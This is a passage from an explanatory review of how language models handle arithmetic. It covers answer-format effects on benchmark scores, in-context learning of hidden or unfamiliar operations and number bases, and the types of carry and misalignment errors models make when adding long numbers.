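Jia and Mu describe the gains as 20 to 54 points, although the smallest gain in their figures is 26. On GSM8K and MMLU, none of the responses had the required steps even with demonstrations, so the demonstrations did not teach the model this layout. The model also did not need the layout to answer correctly.

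The zero-shot MMLU score is below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. Some responses probably contained no readable choice, although a score this low could also occur by chance with only 50 questions. Unlike OLMo-2 1B, Gemma solved half of the GSM8K problems without demonstrations, so it must have attempted at least half of them.

The BBH scores warrant more caution. When people checked a sample of responses from the instruction-tuned Gemma, they found 18 correct BBH answers that the scorer had marked wrong. In 15 of them, the extraction program had picked up a stray letter "A". If the base model's responses went through a similar program, some of its apparent errors may also have been correct answers.

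### Training that replaces the demonstrations

Instruction tuning can teach a model in advance much of what demonstrations in the prompt would show it. Chang and Bergen (2023) explain in *Language Model Behavior* that a model tuned on other tasks can often perform a new one without examples. The tuning data also shows the usual form of an answer and where it should end. A base model has to infer all of this from the prompt, which is much easier when the prompt includes three solved problems.

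Gemma's scores give a rough idea of how much the effects of demonstrations and instruction tuning overlap. The instruction-tuned version scored 86.5% on GSM8K, 74.8% on MMLU and 57.9% on BBH. Giving the base model three demonstrations closed about 71%, 92% and 56% of the gaps between its zero-shot scores and those of the tuned version. The rest of each gap may come from remaining formatting problems or from skills the model learned during tuning. These percentages are approximate because the base model was tested on only 50 questions per benchmark.

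Instruction-tuned models can still depend on demonstrations. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted the problem as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Without demonstrations, the Llama3-70B base model solved 90.8% of GSM8K problems, and its instruction-tuned version scored 32.7 percentage points lower. With eight demonstrations, the base model solved 95.4% and the tuned version 91.5%. The paper concludes that instruction tuning may have made the models more dependent on demonstrations.

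This is evidence against the simple view that tuning makes demonstrations unnecessary, but the comparison gives the base models an advantage. Their 20 attempts each began with a different first token, which makes it more likely that at least one will start an answer, while the tuned models sampled in the ordinary way. Counting only the best of the 20 attempts also hides formatting failures. A model with an 11% chance of giving a readable, correct answer on each independent attempt would succeed at least once in about 90% of cases. The base model could therefore score highly even if most of its responses were unusable. In recent instruction-tuned models, even worked examples seem to help mainly with the answer format.

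Reinforcement learning can also teach the form of an answer. In the version used for mathematics, a program checks the answers, so training works only if some responses are correct. Under the zero-shot template, a group of eight attempts by OLMo-2 1B had a 99.4% chance of containing no correct answer and so providing no training signal. With three demonstrations in the prompt, 80% of groups provided one, so Hou kept the demonstrations in the main training runs.

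Hou also tried reinforcement learning from the bare question. In the better of two runs, the share of boxed answers rose from 23% to 69% and greedy accuracy rose from 0.0% to 8.9%. Hou describes this as learning the answer format first and then some arithmetic. The other run reached only 1.3%, because the outcome depended on which few early responses happened to be correct. Hou says the better run recovered about half of what three demonstrations provide, but this compares the run's greedy accuracy with the 18.3% that demonstrations reach under sampling. With greedy decoding, demonstrations reach 42.3%, and the run recovered about a fifth of that.

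If the starting prompt suppresses answers, later training can look more effective than it is. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning under three prompts, and with suitable training problems it reached about 40% under each. Measured from the starting scores in the earlier table, it gained about 32 points with the DeepSeek-R1-Zero template, 16 with Qwen's own template and 7 with the bare question. Most of the 32-point gain came from restoring an ability that the template had suppressed.

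Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured this kind of gain by rescoring the outputs of base models and of versions trained by reinforcement learning, mostly on mathematics. On three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, the trained models scored an average of 22.5 points higher than the base models when public programs extracted the answers. The difference fell to 4.0 points when the same outputs were scored with a single program that accepted answers stated either in a box or in ordinary prose, so 82% of the reported gain came from the form of the answers. The base models tended to write sentences such as "The correct answer is B", while the trained models put the letter in a box, which most of the public programs checked first. Form still accounted for 79% of the gain when the prompt explicitly requested a box.

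This result does not hold on GSM8K or MATH-500, where 96% to 97% of the readable responses from both kinds of model contained a box. Using programs that read only the box, Lyu found almost no gain from format on these tests. The same was true of the multiple-choice tests for one larger pair of 32-billion-parameter models, trained with a different method.

### Missed answers and real inability

Researchers can test whether format explains a low score by rescoring the same outputs leniently. Accuracy should rise if the model gave correct answers in the wrong form. If it stays low, the correct answers are missing from the outputs. Without this test, the format explanation is hard to refute if it covers every response without a correct answer, because a model that cannot do arithmetic also produces such responses.

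The test has given mixed results. Phi-3.5-mini's rise from 37% to 75% supports the format explanation. But *zip2zip++* also scored a version of the model that processed compressed text by an older method, and this version rose only from 4% to 36%, 39 points behind the original. Its strict score understated how many problems it could solve, but the compression had also made it worse at solving them. Munjal and colleagues found that a standard grader put the base version of Qwen3-14B 10.8 points ahead of the instruction-tuned version on MATH-500, but the lead shrank to 0.8 points with a grader that was better at recognising equivalent mathematical notation.

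Lenient rescoring can also be wrong, since the last number in a response may be an intermediate result or match the answer by luck. *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that a strict rule found no answer in more than 200 test responses from each of three model versions, while the last-number rule found a number in all but one. Many of these numbers were correct, but the paper does not attribute the whole difference between the versions to formatting. Reading a sample of the disputed responses would be a useful check.

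There is also a case for keeping the strict score. Someone who feeds a model's answers into other software needs them in the right form, and failing to follow a clear instruction is a weakness. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses lenient reading only to diagnose failures, never to replace the strict result. That seems sensible for judging a product, but the lenient score is more informative about a model's arithmetic.

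When a model merely repeats a question, rescoring its response cannot show whether it could have answered. To find out, researchers have to change the prompt and ask the same question again. Adding demonstrations revealed some hidden ability in OLMo-2 1B, as it did in GPT-J, whose addition score rose from 1.6% to 88.2%. But format did not explain all of OLMo's errors. With three demonstrations, 75.9% of all its responses were well-formed but wrong. Some of these errors came from sampling, but even with greedy decoding the model failed on more than half of the problems.

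## Recognising an operation versus learning one from demonstrations

A model can identify the operation from the word "plus" in a question, but if the question is "48 # 76 =" and the prompt doesn't define #, the demonstrations are the only clue. The model could use them to identify # as an operation it knows from training, which is task recognition, or to acquire a rule it did not have, which is task learning. GPT-J's jump in addition accuracy after two demonstrations requires only recognition, since sums are common in its training text. Unfamiliar operations are a better test of whether a model can learn a new rule from demonstrations.

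### Demonstrations as evidence about the task

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known account of recognition. It starts from the fact that most documents keep to one subject. In a short biography, the name usually comes before the nationality and the nationality before the occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading. It can make the same inference from the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", which makes "Polish" the likely continuation.

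Xie and colleagues call the hidden kind of document a concept. In arithmetic it corresponds to a task, such as addition. Their formula, written for a finite list of tasks, is

P(answer | prompt) = sum over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt).

The model's prediction is an average of the predictions under each possible task, weighted by the task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to the task's prior probability (before any demonstrations) times the probability of the demonstrations under that task.

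Suppose that, after training, a model assigns prior probabilities of 0.6 to # meaning addition, 0.3 to multiplication and 0.1 to subtraction. The table shows how two demonstrations change these probabilities.

| Operation | Prior | After "2 # 2 = 4" | After "3 # 2 = 6" as well | Its answer to "48 # 76" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.6 | 2/3 | 0 | 124 |
| Multiplication | 0.3 | 1/3 | 1 | 3,648 |
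| Subtraction | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | −28 |

The demonstration "2 # 2 = 4" rules out subtraction but fits the other two operations, so the ratio of their weights stays at two to one. After "3 # 2 = 6", only multiplication is left. A third demonstration would add nothing, which is consistent with the early levelling-off on ordinary addition.

Printed sums contain mistakes, so a realistic model would not rule out an operation completely. Suppose that, under each operation, the right answer has probability 0.98 and each of 200 wrong answers has probability 0.0001. Multiplication then gets more than 99.9% of the weight, which is practically the same outcome as ruling out the other operations.

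If the true operation has a prior of zero, however, demonstrations can never give it any weight, because zero multiplied by anything is zero. Suppose the true rule is "multiply, then add one", its prior is zero, and the demonstrations are "2 # 2 = 5" and "3 # 2 = 7". These answers are equally unlikely under the three known operations, so the weights stay at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The model's best guess for "48 # 76" is still 124, and more demonstrations of this kind will not change it.

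The formula also separates identifying a task from carrying it out. Demonstrations can raise the probability of the right task, but the probability of the right answer given the task depends on how well the model calculates. Even if a model assigns all its probability to # meaning multiplication, it can still get 48 × 76 wrong.

Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough demonstrations, the predictor's best guess becomes as good as possible if the task is one of those that generated the training text and each demonstration provides more evidence about the task than the prompt's odd structure takes away. The structure is odd because, for example, "Mahatma Gandhi" rarely follows "German" in a real biography. The proof assumes that the model has learned the distribution of its training text exactly and that simple random processes produced this text.

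They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations, but in-context learning failed when the prompts came from five new concepts. It also failed when the training text contained only one concept, presumably because such text doesn't train a model to tell concepts apart.

In some of these experiments, the first few demonstrations lowered accuracy below the zero-shot level and further ones restored it. Xie and colleagues suggest that the unnatural structure of the prompt distracts the model at first. This does not explain why the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 added well after one demonstration but worse after 50.

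Other evidence suggests that the account is at best an approximation. The order of the two demonstrations in the worked example does not affect the final weights, but in the experiment with artificial text, reordering the same four demonstrations changed accuracy by 10% to 40%. *AutoElicit* (2024) also cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. Roughly, this property means that the learner's predictions should not drift, on average, as it takes in further examples drawn from those same predictions. *AutoElicit* tests separately for each task whether a model behaves like a Bayesian learner.

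The claim that a model cannot learn a task absent from its training is also open to dispute. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes work in which transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, imitated a Bayesian predictor and also generalised to classes of function they had not been trained on. The answer depends largely on what counts as a known task. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining familiar content with general operations it has learned, such as copying or reordering. A model might be able to learn "multiply, then add one" in this way even if the rule never appeared in its training text.

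### Random and meaningless labels

Most of the direct evidence for recognition comes from classification, where a model chooses from a few labels. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. A prompt might then contain "The movie is great. The sentiment is negative." Accuracy fell only a little. The demonstrations still showed that the inputs were reviews and the answers were sentiments, and the models could apparently already distinguish positive reviews from negative ones.

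Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, point out that most of those experiments used 16 demonstrations and models of at most 13 billion parameters. They varied both the number of demonstrations and the model size, testing models from three families, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification datasets. The datasets covered sentiment, toxic language, topic and stance, and whether one sentence follows from or paraphrases another.

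| Setting | Demonstrations | Intended to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | Natural wording, correct labels | Recognition and learning together |
| Random | Natural wording, labels drawn at random | Recognition |
| Abstract | No description of the task, labels such as 0 and 1 | Learning |

In the abstract setting, the researchers randomly assigned numbers to classes for each prompt, because even a bare digit can carry associations from training. For example, the models tended to treat 0 as negative.

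Accuracy with random labels hardly changed as the models grew or saw more demonstrations. Even very small models could recognise a task to some extent. With eight demonstrations, the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 scored about 10 points above chance, and the smallest model in Meta's OPT family about 5 points.

With abstract labels, additional demonstrations barely helped small models, while large ones improved steeply. GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) and OPT (66 billion) matched their scores with the correct natural labels after only 16 demonstrations. LLaMA (65 billion) also improved but remained further behind. Larger models and longer prompts helped less on the harder task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

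These results show that large models can connect familiar categories to new labels, but not that they learned new categories. If all the angry reviews have the label 1, a model could recognise the task as sentiment analysis and then use 1 for "negative". Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it might count as an advanced form of task recognition.

The results also may not carry over to arithmetic. In a sentiment task with two labels, the prompt shows both permitted answers, and a guess or a random label is right about half the time. In arithmetic, the answer to a new sum is usually a number that appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to calculate it, and recognising that the task is addition helps little if the model adds badly.

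The effect of wrong answers would probably also depend on whether the prompt states the operation. Suppose a prompt swaps the answers to two sums, giving "31 + 25 = 81, 62 + 19 = 56". The plus signs still identify the operation, so a model might well ignore the errors and add correctly. If # replaced the plus signs, the same demonstrations would be useless or misleading.

People use the term "task recognition" differently. Pan and colleagues define it as the part of a model's performance that does not depend on which answer is paired with which input. Identifying # as addition does depend on that pairing, so it falls outside their definition. It still counts as recognition in the broader sense used here, because the model can already add.

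### Hiding the operation behind a symbol

Razeghi and colleagues ran this test on GPT-J. They replaced "plus" or "times" in their addition and multiplication questions with #, so a question read "What is 48 # 76?". All the demonstrations in a prompt used the same hidden operation.

The table compares GPT-J's score on questions written with # to its score on the same questions with the operation named. The estimated share is the first score divided by the second. It roughly indicates how often GPT-J applied the right operation, assuming it calculated equally well in both cases.

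| GPT-J-6B, by number of demonstrations | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, named (%) | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.6 | 88.6 |
| Addition, hidden (%) | 7.8 | 9.8 | 19.8 | 26.2 |
| Estimated share using addition | 9% | 11% | 22% | 30% |
| Multiplication, named (%) | 35.9 | 39.2 | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| Multiplication, hidden (%) | 3.1 | 5.7 | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| Estimated share using multiplication | 9% | 15% | 22% | 27% |

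Hidden addition scored more than twice as high as hidden multiplication after 16 demonstrations, but the estimated shares are close throughout. This suggests that GPT-J was about equally bad at identifying the two operations, and that the scores differed mostly because it was worse at multiplication. The estimate is rough, since the model may have identified the operation more often for easy sums or guessed some answers.

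An ideal Bayesian predictor would have done far better than GPT-J. The sum and product of two positive whole numbers are equal only when both numbers are 2, so a single demonstration nearly always tells addition from multiplication. Other possible meanings of # should not have been hard to rule out either. Suppose GPT-J started with odds of one in a million for addition, would give the right sum a probability of 0.9 if # meant addition, and would otherwise treat 200 numbers as equally likely. Each demonstration of addition would then multiply the odds by 0.9 × 200 = 180. Three demonstrations would bring them to about six to one in favour of addition, whereas GPT-J's estimated share was 30% after 16.

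The ideal predictor is given the probability of each demonstration under each task, whereas GPT-J has to work out how well a demonstration fits a task. To use "31 # 25 = 56" as evidence, it must relate 56 to the two earlier numbers with the limited computation available at each token, then make the result available when it answers a later question. The ability to add when the prompt contains the word "plus" may not be enough for this.

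Razeghi and colleagues conclude that GPT-J could not infer the operation and may have been matching patterns from its training text. It was also more accurate on sums with numbers that appear often in that text. Its slow improvement with more demonstrations suggests that it did sometimes infer the operation, though not reliably. GPT-J dates from 2021 and is small by current standards, and the results with abstract labels suggest that larger models would connect a new symbol to a known operation more easily.

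### Addition in other bases

Changing the number base changes the operation but keeps the familiar digits and plus sign. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine instead of ten. To add 48 and 76 in base 9, one first adds 8 and 6 to get fourteen, which is one nine and five ones, so one writes 5 and carries 1. In the next column, 4 + 7 plus the carried 1 makes twelve, which is nine plus three, so the answer is 135.

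Adding the same digits gives 124 in base 10, 113 in base 11 and BE in base 16, where A to F stand for ten to fifteen. The procedure is always column addition, so a model that has learned it in general form should need only the value at which to carry in the new base.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested this with 1,000 two-digit additions in each of five bases. The prompt stated the base and listed its digits. For the unfamiliar bases, they used only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the instruction and added in base 10 would score zero.

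A model could also fail because it did not understand what the base meant. To check this, the researchers asked for the number that follows a given one. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's highest digit, so adding one requires a carry. In base 9, for example, the number after 48 is 50. The other half used numbers ending in 0, which require no carry.

The table gives the scores without demonstrations or a request for written working.

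| Accuracy (%) | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, addition | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4, next number | 98.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-3.5, addition | 8.3 | 6.6 | 100.0 | 3.8 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5, next number | 96.5 | 77.0 | 100.0 | 56.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude, addition | 22.3 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 6.6 | 32.4 |
| PaLM-2, addition | 6.4 | 2.2 | 98.7 | 3.4 | 23.4 |

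All four models were nearly perfect in base 10 and much worse in the other bases. Misunderstanding the base can explain only a small part of GPT-4's errors. In base 9, GPT-4 found the next number 90% of the time but added correctly only 23.4% of the time. GPT-3.5 nearly always counted correctly in base 8 but hardly ever added correctly. The low scores of Claude and PaLM-2 are harder to interpret because these models also failed about half of the counting questions in some bases.

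The models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Wu and colleagues attribute this to training data, since bases 8 and 16 are more common. Sums run to an extra digit more often in base 9 than in base 10, which could also make base 9 harder. They do so even more often in base 8, where GPT-4 scored 82.3%, so the difference between bases 8 and 9 is good evidence that task coverage matters.

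Wu and colleagues then gave GPT-4 up to 16 demonstrations with written working that explained each column and its carry. The zero-shot scores below differ from those above because here the prompt asked the model to think step by step.

| GPT-4, accuracy (%) by number of demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 8 | 60.2 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| Base 9 | 38.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 85.8 | 88.4 |
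| Base 10 | 98.2 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Base 11 | 56.5 | 25.7 | 44.0 | 68.4 | 79.6 | 86.9 |
| Base 16 | 74.0 | 49.1 | 57.8 | 70.6 | 83.5 | 88.7 |

GPT-4 needed little more than one demonstration in base 8. It could probably do most of these sums already, since it had scored 82.3% without any working, so the demonstration seems to have helped it recognise the operation, or at least apply a method it knew. In base 9, accuracy rose gradually over 16 demonstrations, as we would expect if the model was learning something new. The gap to base 10 closed in base 8, but a gap of 11 to 13 points remained in the other three bases. Wu and colleagues doubt that more demonstrations would close it, because the gains were shrinking.

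The first demonstration lowered accuracy in bases 11 and 16. The researchers suspect this is because both bases use letters as digits. Base 16 had also lost its advantage over base 9 by the second demonstration, so the scores depended less on how common a base is once the prompt showed the method.

The gradual improvement in base 9 does not prove that GPT-4 learned a general rule. The model may have seen base-9 addition in training, since text about number bases exists on the web and Wu and colleagues do not claim that such addition was absent from the training data. It could also have found many of the column sums it needed in the prompt, because sixteen two-digit sums have 32 columns and base 9 has only 45 pairs of digits if order is ignored.

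An experiment in *Case-Based or Rule-Based* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that models rely on such close matches. Without demonstrations, a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% on 100 three-digit additions in base 9, with a reported spread of ±10.5 points. Some of these sums, such as 236 + 321 = 557, have the same answer in base 10. The score was 8.0% when those sums were excluded.

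For each question, the researchers then gave the model ten demonstrations with written working. Five were random sums. The other five differed from the question in only one digit, so most of their columns were the same. They estimated how much each demonstration contributed by removing every possible combination within each group. The similar sums contributed significantly more than the random ones.

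Hu and colleagues infer that the model took shortcuts from similar cases instead of extracting the rule for base 9. They doubt that a model can learn a rule from demonstrations if it did not learn that rule in training. The experiment supports the claim about shortcuts better than this broader conclusion. It covered only 14 questions, chosen because demonstrations had raised accuracy on them by more than 80%. Also, a model that knew the rule might still copy from near-identical sums because doing so is efficient.

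Their explanation helps reconcile the base-9 results with the experiments on random labels. Almost any demonstration of a task can prompt a model to use an ability it already has, but if the model lacks the ability, only demonstrations that contain part of the answer help much.

Hu and colleagues also compared prompts whose five demonstrations gave only answers, showed ordinary working, or quoted and followed explicit rules for each step. In base 9, prompts with explicit rules still worked well, while accuracy with the other two kinds was far lower than in base 10. In base-10 addition, however, following the rules gave worse results than answering directly, which the researchers suggest is because the model had already learned shortcuts for familiar sums.

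All of these models date from 2023 or early 2024. Their scores are evidence about how demonstrations work, but are probably a poor guide to how well the reasoning models of 2026 add in base 9, since those models write out much longer working.

### Off-by-one addition

A simpler change to addition is to make every answer one too large, as in "1 + 1 = 3, 2 + 2 = 5, 3 + 3 =", where the expected continuation is 7. This task is probably uncommon in training text, but it has two familiar steps, adding the numbers and then adding one, so it is a good test of whether a model can combine known operations into a new one.

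In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) studied how language models do this internally. They copied activations between prompts with ordinary sums and prompts with off-by-one sums to find which parts of the model produced the extra one. They identified attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position.

Earlier research described induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that came next the last time. The heads in this study work similarly, but they carry over an operation, "add one", instead of a token. Several heads act in parallel, each supplying a different part of the operation. The model still computes the sum using its ordinary addition.

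This goes beyond choosing from a fixed list of whole tasks, because the demonstrations change the result of a known calculation. The Bayesian account can accommodate it if the list includes combinations of known steps, which gives off-by-one addition a small prior probability instead of zero. But this weakens the account somewhat, because it is hard to say in advance which combinations a model has available.

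Ye and colleagues found that the same mechanism contributes to addition in base 8. Such tasks are closely related arithmetically. In base 9, the sum 25 + 16 is 42, one more than the base-10 answer of 41, because the carry happens at nine instead of ten. But the extra one is needed only when the ones digits total nine or more, and a carry from the tens column adds a further ten. That is why 48 + 76 is 135 in base 9, eleven more than 124. A model that always adds one would get many base-9 sums wrong, so it also has to learn from the demonstrations when the correction applies.

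### Symbols with no fixed meaning

In all of these tests, language models' existing knowledge of numbers makes it hard to tell what they learned from the prompt. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *In-Context Algebra* by training small transformers on symbols whose meaning changes from one sequence to the next.

The symbols stand for elements of groups. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, subject to a few laws. The hours on a clock form a group in which 11 combined with 3 gives 2. The training data used clocks with three to ten hours, and the rotations and reflections of a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each sequence contained 200 facts such as "ab = c", written with 16 symbols whose meanings the researchers reassigned for each sequence. The letter a might mean "two hours" in one sequence and "flip the square" in the next,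 so the model could work out its meaning only from the other facts in the sequence.

The model could answer many questions by copying, because the same fact had appeared earlier in the sequence. The researchers therefore also tested it on products that had not appeared in either order ("ab" or "ba"). With enough facts in the prompt, it was nearly always right on these too.

The model used several methods. One was to find the identity, the element that leaves others unchanged. If a sequence contains "dc = c", then d is the identity and "dp" must be p. Another was elimination, which works because combining an element with two different elements never gives the same result. In a group with three elements, x, y and z, if the prompt states that "xx = y" and "xy = z", then "xz" must be x. The model was weaker at chaining facts together. It scored about 60% on questions designed to require this,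 compared with at least 92% on those designed for copying, the identity or elimination.

The copying method resembles the reliance on similar cases in base 9. A single attention head did most of the copying, and it copied false facts as readily as true ones. When the researchers added a fact with the wrong answer next to the correct one, the head raised the probability of both answers.

The model was also nearly perfect on groups that were absent from its training. There are five different groups with eight elements, and the training data included two of them, the eight-hour clock and the symmetries of the square. The model was tested on the other three, and by ordinary standards it worked out each new operation from the facts in the prompt.

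However, it did so with laws that every group obeys and that its training had covered thoroughly. Its accuracy was lower on structures that obey fewer of these laws, and collapsed on structures with no laws. This collapse isn't evidence against the model, because the known entries in a table of arbitrary products give no information about a missing one. The results on the new groups suggest a broader version of the Bayesian account, in which training supplies a family of possible operations and the demonstrations narrow it down to one that the model may not have seen before.

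It is uncertain how much of this applies to large language models doing ordinary arithmetic. The transformers studied were small and trained only on such puzzles, and they could see up to 200 facts about operations with at most 100 products each. Two-digit addition has 10,000 possible questions, and a prompt with 16 demonstrations covers a tiny fraction of them. A model cannot fill in the rest by elimination, so it needs a method of calculation.

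## Calculation errors when the model must answer at once

A model can recognise the operation and answer in a readable form but still write the wrong number. These errors show most clearly when the model writes only the answer, because it must then produce the leading digit before writing down any carries.

### The first digit can depend on the last

In the sum 2847 + 5156 = 8003, the units add up to 13 and carry 1 into the tens. The tens then add up to 10 and carry 1 into the hundreds, which also add up to 10 and carry 1 into the thousands. The first digit is therefore 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. If the second number were 5152, no column would carry and the answer would be 7999. Changing the last digit of one number can therefore change the first digit of the answer.

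A model writes the thousands digit first, so it has to work out the whole chain of carries while computing a single token, and it cannot correct the digit later. A typical mistake is to write 7003 instead of 8003. The model misses the carry into the thousands and writes 2 + 5 = 7, but gets the other digits right. If it had lost the carry from the units and calculated the other digits consistently with that mistake, it would have written 7993, so 7003 suggests that it works out the carries separately for each digit.

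Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, propose that models look only one column ahead when they write a digit. In the example, the hundreds digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the tens do. A model that looks no further than the hundreds cannot determine whether the first digit is 7 or 8. The tens digits also add up to 9, so it cannot determine whether the second digit is 9 or 0. The last two digits are certain because 7 + 6 produces a carry. The possible answers are 7003, 7903, 8003 and 8903. For most sums, one column is enough, because two random digits add up to 9 only one time in ten, and any other total determines the carry.

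In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) asked the instruction-tuned model Olmo-3 7B for sums with the units first. Accuracy was 56.9%, compared with 85.9% on a different set of sums in the usual order. In principle, writing the units first should remove the difficulty, since each digit then needs only its own column and one carry. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), which uses addition as a training task for transformers, notes that reversing the answer reduces its long-range dependencies. But models trained on ordinary text have rarely seen numbers written backwards, and for Olmo-3 7B the familiar order evidently mattered more to its accuracy than the easier dependencies.

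### Two kinds of error in long sums

In the Google study *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested how models add much longer numbers. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked "What is A + B? Write just the answer", for a total of 10,000 sums per model.

The researchers scored responses very leniently, removing commas and accepting any response that contained a run of digits equal to the sum. "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" would pass if the sum were 1234, although "1 234" with a space would not. Few of the errors can therefore be correct answers marked wrong. The researchers also tried other prompts, but none significantly improved accuracy.

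Without tools, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of sums wrong at 20 digits. Models sometimes added longer numbers more accurately than shorter ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with code execution, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python program. Its remaining errors occurred when it miscopied the result or did not run a program.

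Most of the wrong answers are of two types. In a misalignment error, the model adds digits that belong in different columns. For example, 555555 + 123456 is 679011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006. Bie and colleagues counted a wrong answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, allowing shifts of up to ten places in either direction. They estimated that a random answer would pass this test about 0.002% of the time.

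An error is a close carry if the first wrong digit from the left is one too small and the column to its right totals 10, or if the digit is one too large and that column totals 9. These totals include any carry from the right, and they are borderline because a column carries only when it totals 10 or more. The answer 7003 qualifies because its first digit should be 8 and the hundreds total 8 + 1 + 1 = 10.

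This second test is looser, but chance cannot explain its results either. In a random sum, about 9.5% of columns total 9 and 9.5% total 10. If models made off-by-one errors in random places, only about a tenth of them would count as close carries. Bie and colleagues found these two combinations far more often than any others.

| Model | Can reason unseen before answering | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two types (%) |
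|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | up to 3 | 77.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | no | 1 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | yes | up to 3 | 87.9 |
| GPT-5 | yes | up to 3 | 62.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | 1 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 1 | 92.4 |

Claude Opus 4.1 made mostly close-carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made mostly misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct answer and sometimes thousands of digits long. The percentages for error types are shares of errors, so they do not measure a model's accuracy. They mainly reflect long numbers, where most errors occurred.

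Even when told to write just the answer, four of the models can first write working that the user does not see (second column of the table). Bie and colleagues describe their subjects as "frontier reasoning models" but do not report whether these four did so. Only GPT-4o and Gemma 3 27B certainly answered at once. The two error types account for more than half of the errors in both, so these errors do occur without hidden working. For the other four models, an error could have arisen either in a direct answer or in unseen working.

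### Shifted digits and tokens

Misaligned answers were usually off by the length of one token. The most common shift was one digit for the Gemini and Gemma models, which use a token for each digit, and three digits for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, whose tokens hold up to three digits. All the models except GPT-5 nearly always shifted the first number to the left. Bie and colleagues suggest that this reflects the habit of writing the longer number first.

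GPT-5 was also significantly more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three digits. Like GPT-4, it groups digits in threes from the left, so numbers of other lengths end in a shorter token. The model made more mistakes when these shorter tokens were present.

The two numbers in each sum had the same length, so their tokens always lined up, and misalignment between them cannot explain the errors. One possible explanation is that when the length is a multiple of three, the tokens match the groups that people separate with commas, which is probably the most common grouping in the training data. Singh and Strouse had earlier improved GPT-4's accuracy at addition by inserting separators that force this grouping.

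The misalignment errors of GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 showed the same three-digit pattern. The models with single-digit tokens didn't show this pattern, but they made more misalignment errors overall. They may lose track of the position more easily because a 60-digit number takes 60 tokens in these models and only 20 in the others.

### How small error rates add up

Close-carry errors are local, and Bie and colleagues propose a simple model of how they accumulate. Suppose that a sum has n close carries, that the model gets each one wrong with probability p regardless of the others, and that it makes no other mistakes. It gets the first close carry right with probability 1 − p, the first two with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and all of them with probability

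accuracy = (1 − p)^n.

With p = 0.01 and n = 15, this gives 0.99^15, or about 86%. Roughly a fifth of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so adding two numbers of about 75 digits typically involves 15 of them. A ten-digit sum has about two, and the same model would get 98% of those sums right. Accuracy can therefore fall steadily with length even if the model is equally reliable at every step.

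Bie and colleagues tested this formula by checking where the first error fell. Overall accuracy could not test it, because they chose p to match that accuracy. Under the formula, the probability of exactly i correct close carries followed by an error is p(1 − p)^i. They used sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out answers with other kinds of error. The predictions often nearly matched the results, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, consistent with their higher accuracy on the final digits.

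Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, reject a similar formula that assumes a constant chance of error per output token, because it fitted their data poorly. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with reasoning switched on, so their results do not describe direct answers. They propose that small inaccuracies in how a model attends to earlier tokens build up over the length of the problem, and that the answer goes wrong once the accumulated error passes a threshold.

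Their formula has two parameters. One, r, measures the noise, and the other, q, is roughly the number of directions in which an error can plausibly go. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²)),

where c is the length of the problem. The table compares it with a constant error rate per digit. The parameters are invented so that both formulas give 63% at 100 digits.

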